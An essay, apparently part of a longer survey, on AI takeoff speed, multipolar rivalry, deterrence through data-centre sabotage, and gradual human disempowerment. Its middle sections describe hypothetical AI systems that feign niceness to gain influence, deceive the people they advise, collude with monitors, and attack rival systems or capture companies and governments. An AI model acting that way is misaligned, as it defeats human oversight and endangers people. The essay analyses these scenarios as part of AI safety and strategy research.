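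In an AI race, states may fear a rival's breakthrough rather than its missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this fear. A state that builds a superintelligence and controls it can dominate its rivals, but if the state loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and could do so by corrupting the system's training through hacking or by physically damaging the data centres. The three writers hope that no state will try to dominate the others if it expects this response. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

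*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would lead both sides to slow down rather than race. But it warns that deterrence could escalate into open conflict, and that it would be more likely to delay advanced AI than to stop it permanently. The risk of escalation is most serious when projects become very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage. The only threat left would then be a missile attack, which could start a war between two nuclear powers over AI.

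The plan also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses a related proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumes that states can detect and stop some level of AI progress in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems, and MAIM seems to need much the same assumption. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's three proposers acknowledge. A government could bomb a project that was no threat, or fail to notice one that was. If much of the progress comes from better software, it may leave few signs outside the building.

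The forum post *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that the threats would not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that uncertainty about who will do what would make miscalculation more likely. The nuclear comparison does look weak here. A leader who starts a full nuclear war can expect to lose his own country, while one who damages a data centre might hope for a limited response. The data centre's owner might also think the prize was large enough to justify the risk of hiding the project.

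Defenders of the plan reply that the alternative is worse. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The article argues that a state trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. That may be right about who is to blame, but a justified attack can also start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

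### Whether the danger of war depends on speed

A longer rivalry gives war more chances to start, just as a longer window gives criminals more chances to misuse AI. More powers also means more pairs that could fight, since two powers make one pair and five make ten, though some pairs may have no quarrel. Bostrom says a safe first strike would worry us much less if the countries involved got along as well as Finland and Sweden do.

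However, the incentive to attack is strongest when a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage, which can happen in a fast takeoff. Suppose that rivalry between two powers carries a 1% chance of a major war each year, or just under 10% over ten years. In a six-month takeoff, the same rivalry adds only about half a percent, but if a rival's coming breakthrough also sets off a crisis with a one-in-ten chance of war, the total is slightly over 10%. These numbers are not based on evidence and only illustrate that one bad crisis can carry as much risk of war as a decade of ordinary tension.

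A slow takeoff could include several such crises or none. If rivals copy each breakthrough within months, no one may come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack. A slow takeoff also gives states time to agree on limits and make their weapons less vulnerable to a first strike, as the superpowers did over roughly fifteen years. Getting rid of the weapons proved much harder, and Bostrom notes that the threat of nuclear annihilation remains after decades of effort.

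A state can attack a project only if it knows about the project and has time to act. If one laboratory secretly goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in six weeks, its rivals may find out too late to attack. If four laboratories in two countries do so publicly, both governments have a reason to strike but only weeks to decide. A takeoff of a year or two between close rivals may be more dangerous than either, because each government would have time to see the other pulling ahead and prepare an attack, and might believe that waiting another year would be fatal.

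War remains a danger even with a single leading project. In the slow unipolar future, other states would have fifteen years to watch the consortium's lead grow and consider attacking before it became too strong. The danger of war therefore comes mainly from rivalry, whatever the takeoff speed. A slow, distributed takeoff increases the danger when it keeps several hostile powers close in capability for many years, but could reduce it if they use those years to make a first strike pointless.

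## The case that humans can still lose control in a slow, multipolar takeoff

Several writers think people could lose control of their future in a slow takeoff without any attack, and without any one AI system or country getting far ahead of the others. AI would take over more and more work and decisions, mostly because people handed them over, until people could no longer change course.

The possibility that humans lose control in a slow, multipolar takeoff complicates the usual claim about takeoff, because it resembles both misalignment and the gradual erosion usually associated with slow takeoffs. The best-known accounts differ on whether the AI systems must have the wrong goals, whether several powers must be competing, and when the loss becomes permanent.

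### Optimising what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, described two alternatives to an AI catastrophe in which a powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise. He thought a catastrophe would probably not happen that way.

One argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether he ought to vote for her, because nobody can quickly check whether he decided well. It is also easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

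Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help far more with the measurable goals. Companies would use it to raise profits, and police forces to reduce complaints. At first this would work quite well. Later the AI would find ways to improve the numbers without advancing the goals behind them. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and winning over regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures. When investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would mislead them into thinking they had succeeded.

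People would notice some of these problems and respond with better measures and new rules. But as the economy grew more complicated, fixing the rules would become too hard for people, so they would leave that to AI too, which would again need a measurable goal. Eventually, millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large attempt at reform.

These systems are misaligned because they pursue a stand-in for what people want, but none of them needs to plan a takeover. Competition between states keeps the process going because any state that slowed down would, Christiano expects, fall behind economically and militarily. Competition may not be essential, since a single world government that judged its police by the number of complaints could make the same mistake. But it could correct the mistake more easily because it would have no rival to fear.

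Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the AI was any worse than corporate lobbyists. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the AI workforce to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated their work to it, they would have nothing to replace it with, and it could stop anyone who tried to go back. So humans could lose control permanently well before most of them noticed.

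### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other story involves AI systems that do seek power. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake will score well because doing a good job is how it gets influence. Its results during training would look the same as those of a system that does what its developers intended.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to work out that seeking influence would be useful.

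Once AI systems that seek influence exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. People could build other AI systems to detect the ones that seek influence, but training could make the detectors seek influence too.

For years these systems would mostly be useful, though occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Meanwhile society would come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if a large share of the systems failed at once. From then on, a system that wanted influence might gain more from a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could make a few systems misbehave, and the added disruption would lead others to do the same. Christiano calls this a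 correlated automation failure. He also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

This story requires misaligned goals but not several powers. Christiano thinks that in a fast enough takeoff the same problem would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world, and that a distributed economy gives influence-seeking systems more openings. He thinks faster progress makes both of his stories worse, but he is still worried if there are several years to prepare. The loss of control becomes irreversible when society can no longer survive without the systems, possibly years before any of them turn on it.

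### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and can do most of the managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, and use robots to build almost anything they need. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

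These companies sell many goods to the public very cheaply, which makes them hard to take to court because the law focuses on harm to consumers. They switch to digital currencies that leave regulators little to audit. Even their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims don't include human survival, the companies are too powerful and people depend on them too much for anyone to stop them. Their factories then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

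Critch tells the story several ways to show how little the details matter. AI might replace engineers before managers. Banks might automate instead of being left behind. Governments might demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules would then attract the companies and grow so fast that stricter countries relaxed theirs. In a fast version, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories by the second year. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up.

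The AI in the story is misaligned in the sense that nobody knows quite what it is aiming at, beyond the productive business practices that training rewarded. Without that misalignment, it is less clear that competition would be fatal. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully and compete just as hard, but its shareholders would presumably want to stay alive. Companies could still ruin shared resources, since each might take a little more water than it should, but people have laws for such problems and would have aligned AI to help enforce them. Critch himself thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce the pressure to compete.

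His story requires several competing companies or countries, because competition punishes anyone who holds back. In the version where the banks adapt, the loss of control becomes irreversible when governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

One reader who admired the essay thought its weakest point was the assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to dealing with machines. The reader expected that Critch could answer most of these objections with more detailed scenarios, but the objections do suggest that the process could take much longer than a few years.

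### Institutions that no longer need citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system met the goals people set for it. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions need people. About 60% of American output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly make what people want and pay people to make it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so one that destroys its followers usually disappears.

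AI could remove each of these needs. Companies wouldn't need workers, who would then have less money to spend. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies and, like some oil states, have less reason to listen to their citizens. AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas without any human believers. The danger resembles that of a loyal AI workforce helping someone stage a coup, except that humans could lose control without anyone planning it.

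People might benefit at first. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People could be richer than ever and still control a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing although they have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

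Kulveit and colleagues argue that although a healthy government might restrain a harmful economy, or the reverse, harm can also spread from one to the other. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that gain from automation could do the same with far more money and better tools.

On this account, humans could lose control even if no AI seeks power or has bad goals. Most of the pressure to hand over decisions comes from competition, because a state that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. A single world government would face less of this pressure but might still find that it could manage without its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues don't say when the loss would become permanent, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question. People might not learn that they had passed the threshold until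 they tried to regain control, because AI would weaken the votes, strikes and protests they usually use to correct their governments.

### Selection among AI systems

The 2025 LessWrong essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants nearly all of the optimists' assumptions. In its scenario, superintelligence is probably somewhat nice, developers learn a good deal about stronger systems from experiments on near-human ones, and defensive AI stops any system that tries to improve itself explosively. Earth becomes a protected zone, and something like property rights survives. But developers still haven't completely solved alignment, and no single authority is in charge.

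The writer expects most biological humans to be dead, or the species to be dying out, 10 to 80 years later, and thinks 80 is very unrealistic. Most of the reasoning comes from Hanson. Anyone can copy and modify digital minds, so sooner or later at least one lineage will try to take as many resources as it can, and its descendants will do the same. Everyone can grow at once while the solar system still has unclaimed resources. When those run out, the lineages that take the most will outgrow the rest, and humans live on a planet full of material those lineages could use.

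While playing Factorio, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet, the writer felt some of the temptation to get rid of others who are in the way. The only oil nearby was under a colony of the planet's inhabitants. The writer left them alone but noticed how convenient it would be if they weren't there, and lists several real empires that were less restrained.

How long this would take depends on how quickly AI systems reproduce and how much the greedy ones gain. Suppose a greedy lineage starts with a millionth of the resources that everyone else has, and grows 1% faster than the others in each generation. After *n* generations its resources, as a fraction of everyone else's, are

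0.000001 × 1.01ⁿ

If a greedy lineage of AI systems starts at a millionth of the population and grows 1% faster per generation than the rest, it draws level after about 1,390 generations. That is less than four years if a generation lasts a day, but nearly fourteen centuries if it lasts a year. With a 10% advantage, it takes only 145 generations. These numbers are invented, but they show that "a few decades" is as much a guess about how fast AI systems will copy themselves as a conclusion about evolution. If police AI could hold the advantage at zero, the greedy lineage would stay at a millionth.

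According to the essay, superintelligent systems might see the danger and build a permanent safeguard, which would solve the problem. They would have to do so while the systems that cared about anything besides growth were still the strongest. Even a year's delay might be too long, since a year could contain hundreds or thousands of years of AI experience, and the loss would then be irreversible. The argument depends on there being several powers, because a single dominant authority could prevent the contest. It also assumes that AI eventually becomes misaligned, though the first generations could be kind.

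Later generations might also be kinder than the first. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discussed this in a July 2026 post on his blog, Windows on Theory, titled *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He pictures a continuous series of AI systems, each helping to build the next, and thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink along the series because staying level would be a remarkable coincidence. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they work hard enough. However, developers design and monitor the systems in his series, while the greedy lineages in the LessWrong essay are copies that may be unsupervised.

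The writer is very uncertain about the whole argument but hasn't seen a convincing reply to it. One commenter preferred to muddle through anyway, and asked what somebody who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to make industrialisation go well. That person might have imagined trains and ships but not everything that followed. The commenter argued that planning for a world we can't picture would probably make things harder, but did not claim that muddling through was likely to succeed.

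### Whether people could stop it

If AI assistants served people faithfully, they could warn their users that a new law or contract was part of a larger loss of control, and suggest what to do. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. Such assistants would help most in Christiano's stories, where people lose control partly because AI deceives them. But in those stories, developers never learn to build faithful assistants, and the investors' advisers in the first story take part in the deception.

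Warnings from AI assistants also help less when everyone already understands the danger. A company director may know that automation is weakening the public's position and still automate because competitors are doing it. To prevent this, the assistants would have to negotiate an agreement among thousands of companies and check that everyone kept it. They might do this better than human lawyers and diplomats, but a faithful assistant would also work for a director who wants an exception.

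Barak puts his hopes in monitoring. He thinks current systems fail by misreading a task or pursuing it too eagerly, and that they mostly don't pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, an AI monitor has no reason to collude with the system it is watching, and courts, journalists and ordinary citizens could use strong AI to monitor governments. He accepts that more capable systems might develop secret goals. If they did, he would face Christiano's problem of detectors that also seek influence.

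Law and redistribution might protect people who no longer have any economic power. Barak thinks a permanent underclass is not tenable in a country that remains a democracy. American voters on both sides already share a dislike of AI, and if AI caused most of them real hardship, he expects the government to use the extra growth to pay for a larger safety net. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. Citizens who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so they have lost their economic influence over it while its influence over them has grown.

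Governments do protect people with little economic power, such as children and the very old. But those people have relatives who work and vote, and every state so far has needed at least some of its people, so we have little evidence about how a state that needed none of them would behave. Barak's argument is reassuring about job losses as long as elections still decide who governs, but he thinks AI could undermine that condition too, partly because legislatures and courts have been slower than presidents and ministers to adapt to it.

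People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse and paying little attention to organised resistance, which disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes it less likely that every country would drift into the same condition.

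This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička himself imagines two hostile blocs forming, one of people whose living depends on AI and one of people it has pushed aside. Some of the probability that Kulveit and colleagues give to a gradual loss of control might therefore belong to civil conflict instead.

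### Misalignment or structural risk

Most of these stories count as misalignment by one reasonable test, which is whether the AI did something its users didn't want. Most also meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because the danger would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently.

| Account | Did the AI do something its users didn't want? | Would the danger remain if one person acted differently? |
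|---|---|---|
| Christiano's measurable goals | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Yes | Yes, once many developers have trained such systems |
| Critch's automated companies | Yes, in the end | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Selection after a smooth takeoff | Not at first | Yes, since one greedy lineage is enough |

Both of Christiano's stories are about misalignment, since he presents them as what happens if we fail to build AI that tries to do what people want. Critch blames competition, but he points out that "accident" and his own label can describe the same event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional harm that comes from many agents, not one. The remedies it lists are managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs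 are met.

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had earlier started the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects ordinary selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He sees structural risk even in Yudkowsky's stories, where rival teams talk themselves into cutting corners.

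Several people defended the distinction. One said it separates disasters the developers intended from those they didn't, which is clear enough whatever one thinks about blame. By that definition, a would-be dictator whose AI escapes his control has had an accident, because his intentions no longer affect the outcome. Another defined an accident as something the people who ran the AI's code didn't want. Krueger objected that this assumes somebody runs a single piece of code. His objection is strongest for gradual takeoffs, where thousands of companies run different systems and each system may do roughly what its owner asked.

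How a forecaster labels risks can reverse their ranking. Suppose she gives a sudden AI takeover a 6% chance, gradual loss of control 6%, war 4% and misuse 4%, and that at most one of them happens. The chance that one of them happens is 20% however she groups them.

| Heading | If gradual loss counts as misalignment | If gradual loss counts as structural |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 12%, or 60% of the total | 6%, or 30% of the total |
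| Structural risk (including war) | 4%, or 20% of the total | 10%, or 50% of the total |
| Misuse | 4%, or 20% of the total | 4%, or 20% of the total |

So someone who says a slow takeoff makes structural risk the largest danger may not disagree with someone who says misalignment stays the largest. Reporting gradual loss of control separately avoids this confusion. Better still, a forecaster could say how much each risk would fall if developers solved alignment and how much if competition eased. Solving alignment should prevent most of what Christiano describes, but it would leave much of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

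### A "hot mess" of causes

Barak thinks looking for a single cause may be a mistake. His essay sorts bad outcomes into catastrophic misuse, misalignment, concentration of power among a few people, and a global shift towards authoritarian states. He adds a fifth, which he calls a "hot mess", in which many of these go somewhat wrong at once. He expects things to turn out well on the whole, but he thinks a hot mess is the most likely way for them to turn out badly. He compares it to the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict.

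His example starts with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows data centre construction, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which makes inequality worse. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models, so only laboratories and security agencies can use the best ones. Rumours spread about what these systems can do. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme, and the two countries enter a race like the one for the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

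A forecaster who classifies disasters by their last step would call this scenario a war. It also involves misuse, inequality and a badly designed policy, and Barak includes incidents in which misaligned systems act outside their laboratories without permission. Removing any one of these might have prevented the war, so their shares of the blame could add up to far more than 100%.

Barak also warns that a measure against one danger can increase another. Restricting access to the best models makes misuse harder, but it concentrates power among the people who still have them. In his example, the government restricts access because of a terrorist attack, and the secrecy that follows helps cause the war.

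## How far ahead the leader is and how fast others catch up

Takeoff speed and the number of leading projects affect which AI risk is largest, largely through the size of the leader's advantage and how long it lasts. In Barak's imagined war, for example, the side that strikes first believes it has a temporary lead. The leader's margin is how far the front-runner is ahead of its closest rival, in months or in capability. The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it is widely available.

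A large margin makes misalignment and human seizure of power more dangerous, while a short diffusion lag leaves less time to prepare defences against misuse. Margin and lag can differ a great deal. If three companies stayed within weeks of one another for ten years and never let anyone else use their best systems, the margin would be tiny and the lag very long. Terrorists would gain little, but the governments behind the companies might be close to war.

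### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months. Capability here has to mean something that can double, such as the amount of research that a project's AI can do in a day. A project with a lead of *L* months then has

2^(*L*/*T*)

times the capability of the project behind it. The table starts with a four-month lead and a doubling time of a year, and then speeds progress up.

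| Doubling time | Ratio if the lead stays at four months | Ratio if rivals catch up faster in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.26 |
| 1 month | 16 | 1.26 |

If the lead stays at four months, faster progress turns a modest advantage into a sixteenfold one, which is the simplest reason to expect a fast takeoff to end with one dominant project. But rivals can use AI for research too. If progress becomes twelve times as fast for everyone, a rival that used to need four months to reach the leader's present level will need about ten days, and the leader's advantage will not grow.

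The actual outcome is probably between these cases. If progress becomes twelve times as fast but catching up becomes only three times as fast, the lead shrinks to 40 days and the ratio rises to about 2.5. A lot depends on how rivals catch up, because their own AI research would speed up along with the leader's, but the flow of information through spies, leaks and departing employees might not.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

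In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. His argument relied on leaks being slow. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. In his slow takeoff, thirty years of progress would take between four months and three years, so a lead of that length might be enough for a decisive advantage.

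Companies often have technological leads of that size. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep such a lead for several years, because investors tolerate long periods without profit and people do not leak secrets ten times faster when research is ten times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance of a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

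The example of Germany is weaker than it looks, because Germany in 1939 depended on trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. Kokotajlo himself found a more serious flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead.

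Kokotajlo compares AI projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that a leader responsible for only a small part of overall progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

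A leader that does much of the research itself is in a better position. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano doubted that such a company could do without trade, because it would need other people's chips, energy and private inventions, and competitors who traded for these would grow much faster. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project.

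Christiano accepted that a major country, unlike a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that he expected a company to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI had gained control of the company. On this view, the leading company's lead over other companies matters more than its lead over the army.

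### Whether the leader can strike before others can defend

A lead is useful in a conflict only if the leader can act on it before its rivals protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely the future is to contain one dominant superintelligence instead of several. They consider AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. In their model, an attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready.

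The first system finishes its takeoff and then needs some time to prepare an attack. The second system starts later, finishes a takeoff of the same length, and then needs some time to prepare a defence. The first system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff is on both sides, so it cancels out. In this model, a fifteen-year takeoff is no more likely to leave several powers in place than a six-week one if the three other times are the same.

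A faster takeoff might shorten the lag, but if it shortens every relevant time tenfold, the winner does not change. As with the lead ratio, speed matters only when some things accelerate more than others. If the leader can plan an attack in hours but its rivals must wait months for new equipment to defend themselves, a fast takeoff helps the leader. If the attack depends on factories, speeding up the planning makes less difference.

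Nobody knows how far others will lag behind the leader, or how long an attack or a defence will take to prepare, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about these times into probabilities. The leader is certain to win if preparing a defence takes longer than preparing an attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long might put 92% on at least one of these conditions holding. The leader's chance of winning would then be higher still, because it can also win some of the remaining cases. But if the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with a few days' uncertainty about the lag and the attack, the leader wins only about 0.3% of the time.

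They provisionally expect attack to be faster than defence, partly because of how computer security works. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws and each side has time to find one. The defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the one the attacker found. With much more effort, the defender might find nearly all of them, which could give the defender the advantage. An AI that lets everyone search more thoroughly could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

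The second system could also attack. It starts late, so its attack succeeds only if

attack time + lag < defence time

If an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 40, and the second system is 20 days behind, it can defeat a leader that only defends by striking on day 30, before the defence is ready. But the leader could have struck on day 10. A short lag is especially dangerous when defence is slow, because either side could win and each has a reason to attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second system would usually defend instead, because the leader could destroy it while it was still preparing to attack.

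More rivals make an attack less attractive to the leader, which has to divide its resources and beat every one of them to end up alone. If it has a 90% chance of beating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating five is about 59%. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend, since attacking from second place may leave it exposed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that many projects and uncertainty about who is leading both make a single winner less likely.

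Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a large population of superintelligences would be good for people. Suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity depends on that 10% chance, but in a large population about a tenth should be on humanity's side. People might then survive as junior members of a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that endless conflict between the systems could kill people as bystanders, and that a high enough risk of this might make it safer to gamble on one system.

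Their thought experiment also depends on the systems differing. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. If all ten come from similar training and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. One aligned system out of ten might still achieve little, particularly if the other nine could reach the kind of compromise Yudkowsky described in 2008.

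### Why more capability does not mean as much more power

Research takes computing power as well as capable AI, so a project whose AI is twice as capable as its rivals' does not necessarily have twice their power. Suppose that four projects own the same number of chips, and that a project's research output is its AI's capability multiplied by its chips. The leader does more research than the other three together only if its AI is more than three times as capable as theirs. If capability doubles every four months, that takes a lead of just over six months. A leader that owns half of all the chips needs almost no lead, so concentrated computing power can have the same effect as a large lead.

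A better drone design has no military value until factories produce the drones, and a rival with more factories may be able to copy a captured one. The leader can avoid some of this delay by using software or by persuading people who already have weapons, which is why Kokotajlo worries about a company capturing a government.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which being far ahead may not be enough. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview, gives her guests' view that AI could make a first strike more effective but that near-certain success would remain extremely hard. Nobody can rehearse the strike, or a malware campaign, on the real target. If a country could destroy 95% of an enemy's 400 missiles, twenty would survive. Her guests also think AI-targeted strikes could not reach command bunkers 700 metres underground, though the networks that connect a state's leaders to their weapons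 might be vulnerable. A cyberattack on those networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but even a country with a very large lead in AI would be risking its own cities by trying it.

The threat of losing cities to retaliation probably restrains people who want to dominate the world more than it restrains a misaligned AI that can survive the retaliation. A human government might refuse to accept even a 5% chance of losing its cities, while an equally capable AI might not care about them and so accept the risk.

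Secrecy can help the leader or its rivals. Rivals have no reason to prepare for a lead they don't know about, but hiding a lead has the drawbacks that Hanson and Christiano described. If everybody hides their progress, nobody can be sure they are ahead. That should discourage the calculating systems in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model from attacking, but a frightened government might assume the worst and attack anyway.

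### How large the leads have been

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 AI benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

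A seven-week lead is small in the simple model, giving a ratio of about 1.3 if capability doubles every four months and about 3 if it doubles every month. But a model can lose first place to another model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days. Median tenure therefore understates how far ahead a company can be. It also counts every change in the highest score, however small, and Epoch notes that some leads would last longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

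In June 2026 the two best companies were almost level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6. Judging by their released models, at least two projects were close enough that neither could have counted on dominating the other.

### How quickly others get similar models

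The best evidence about how fast AI capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw access later. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a gap of three months, or about 7 points. The difference between the two results is too small to show much of a trend.

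The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a benchmark of visual reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. But on Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

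Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. They also point out that an open model can be close to the frontier without being very useful. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

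The risk of misuse depends mainly on when people can first download a model good enough to do serious harm, and little on whether a better closed model exists by then. The analyst firm RedMonk applied the same idea to ordinary work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade article. RedMonk took the closed models of November 2025 as good enough for practical use and thought that open-weight models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

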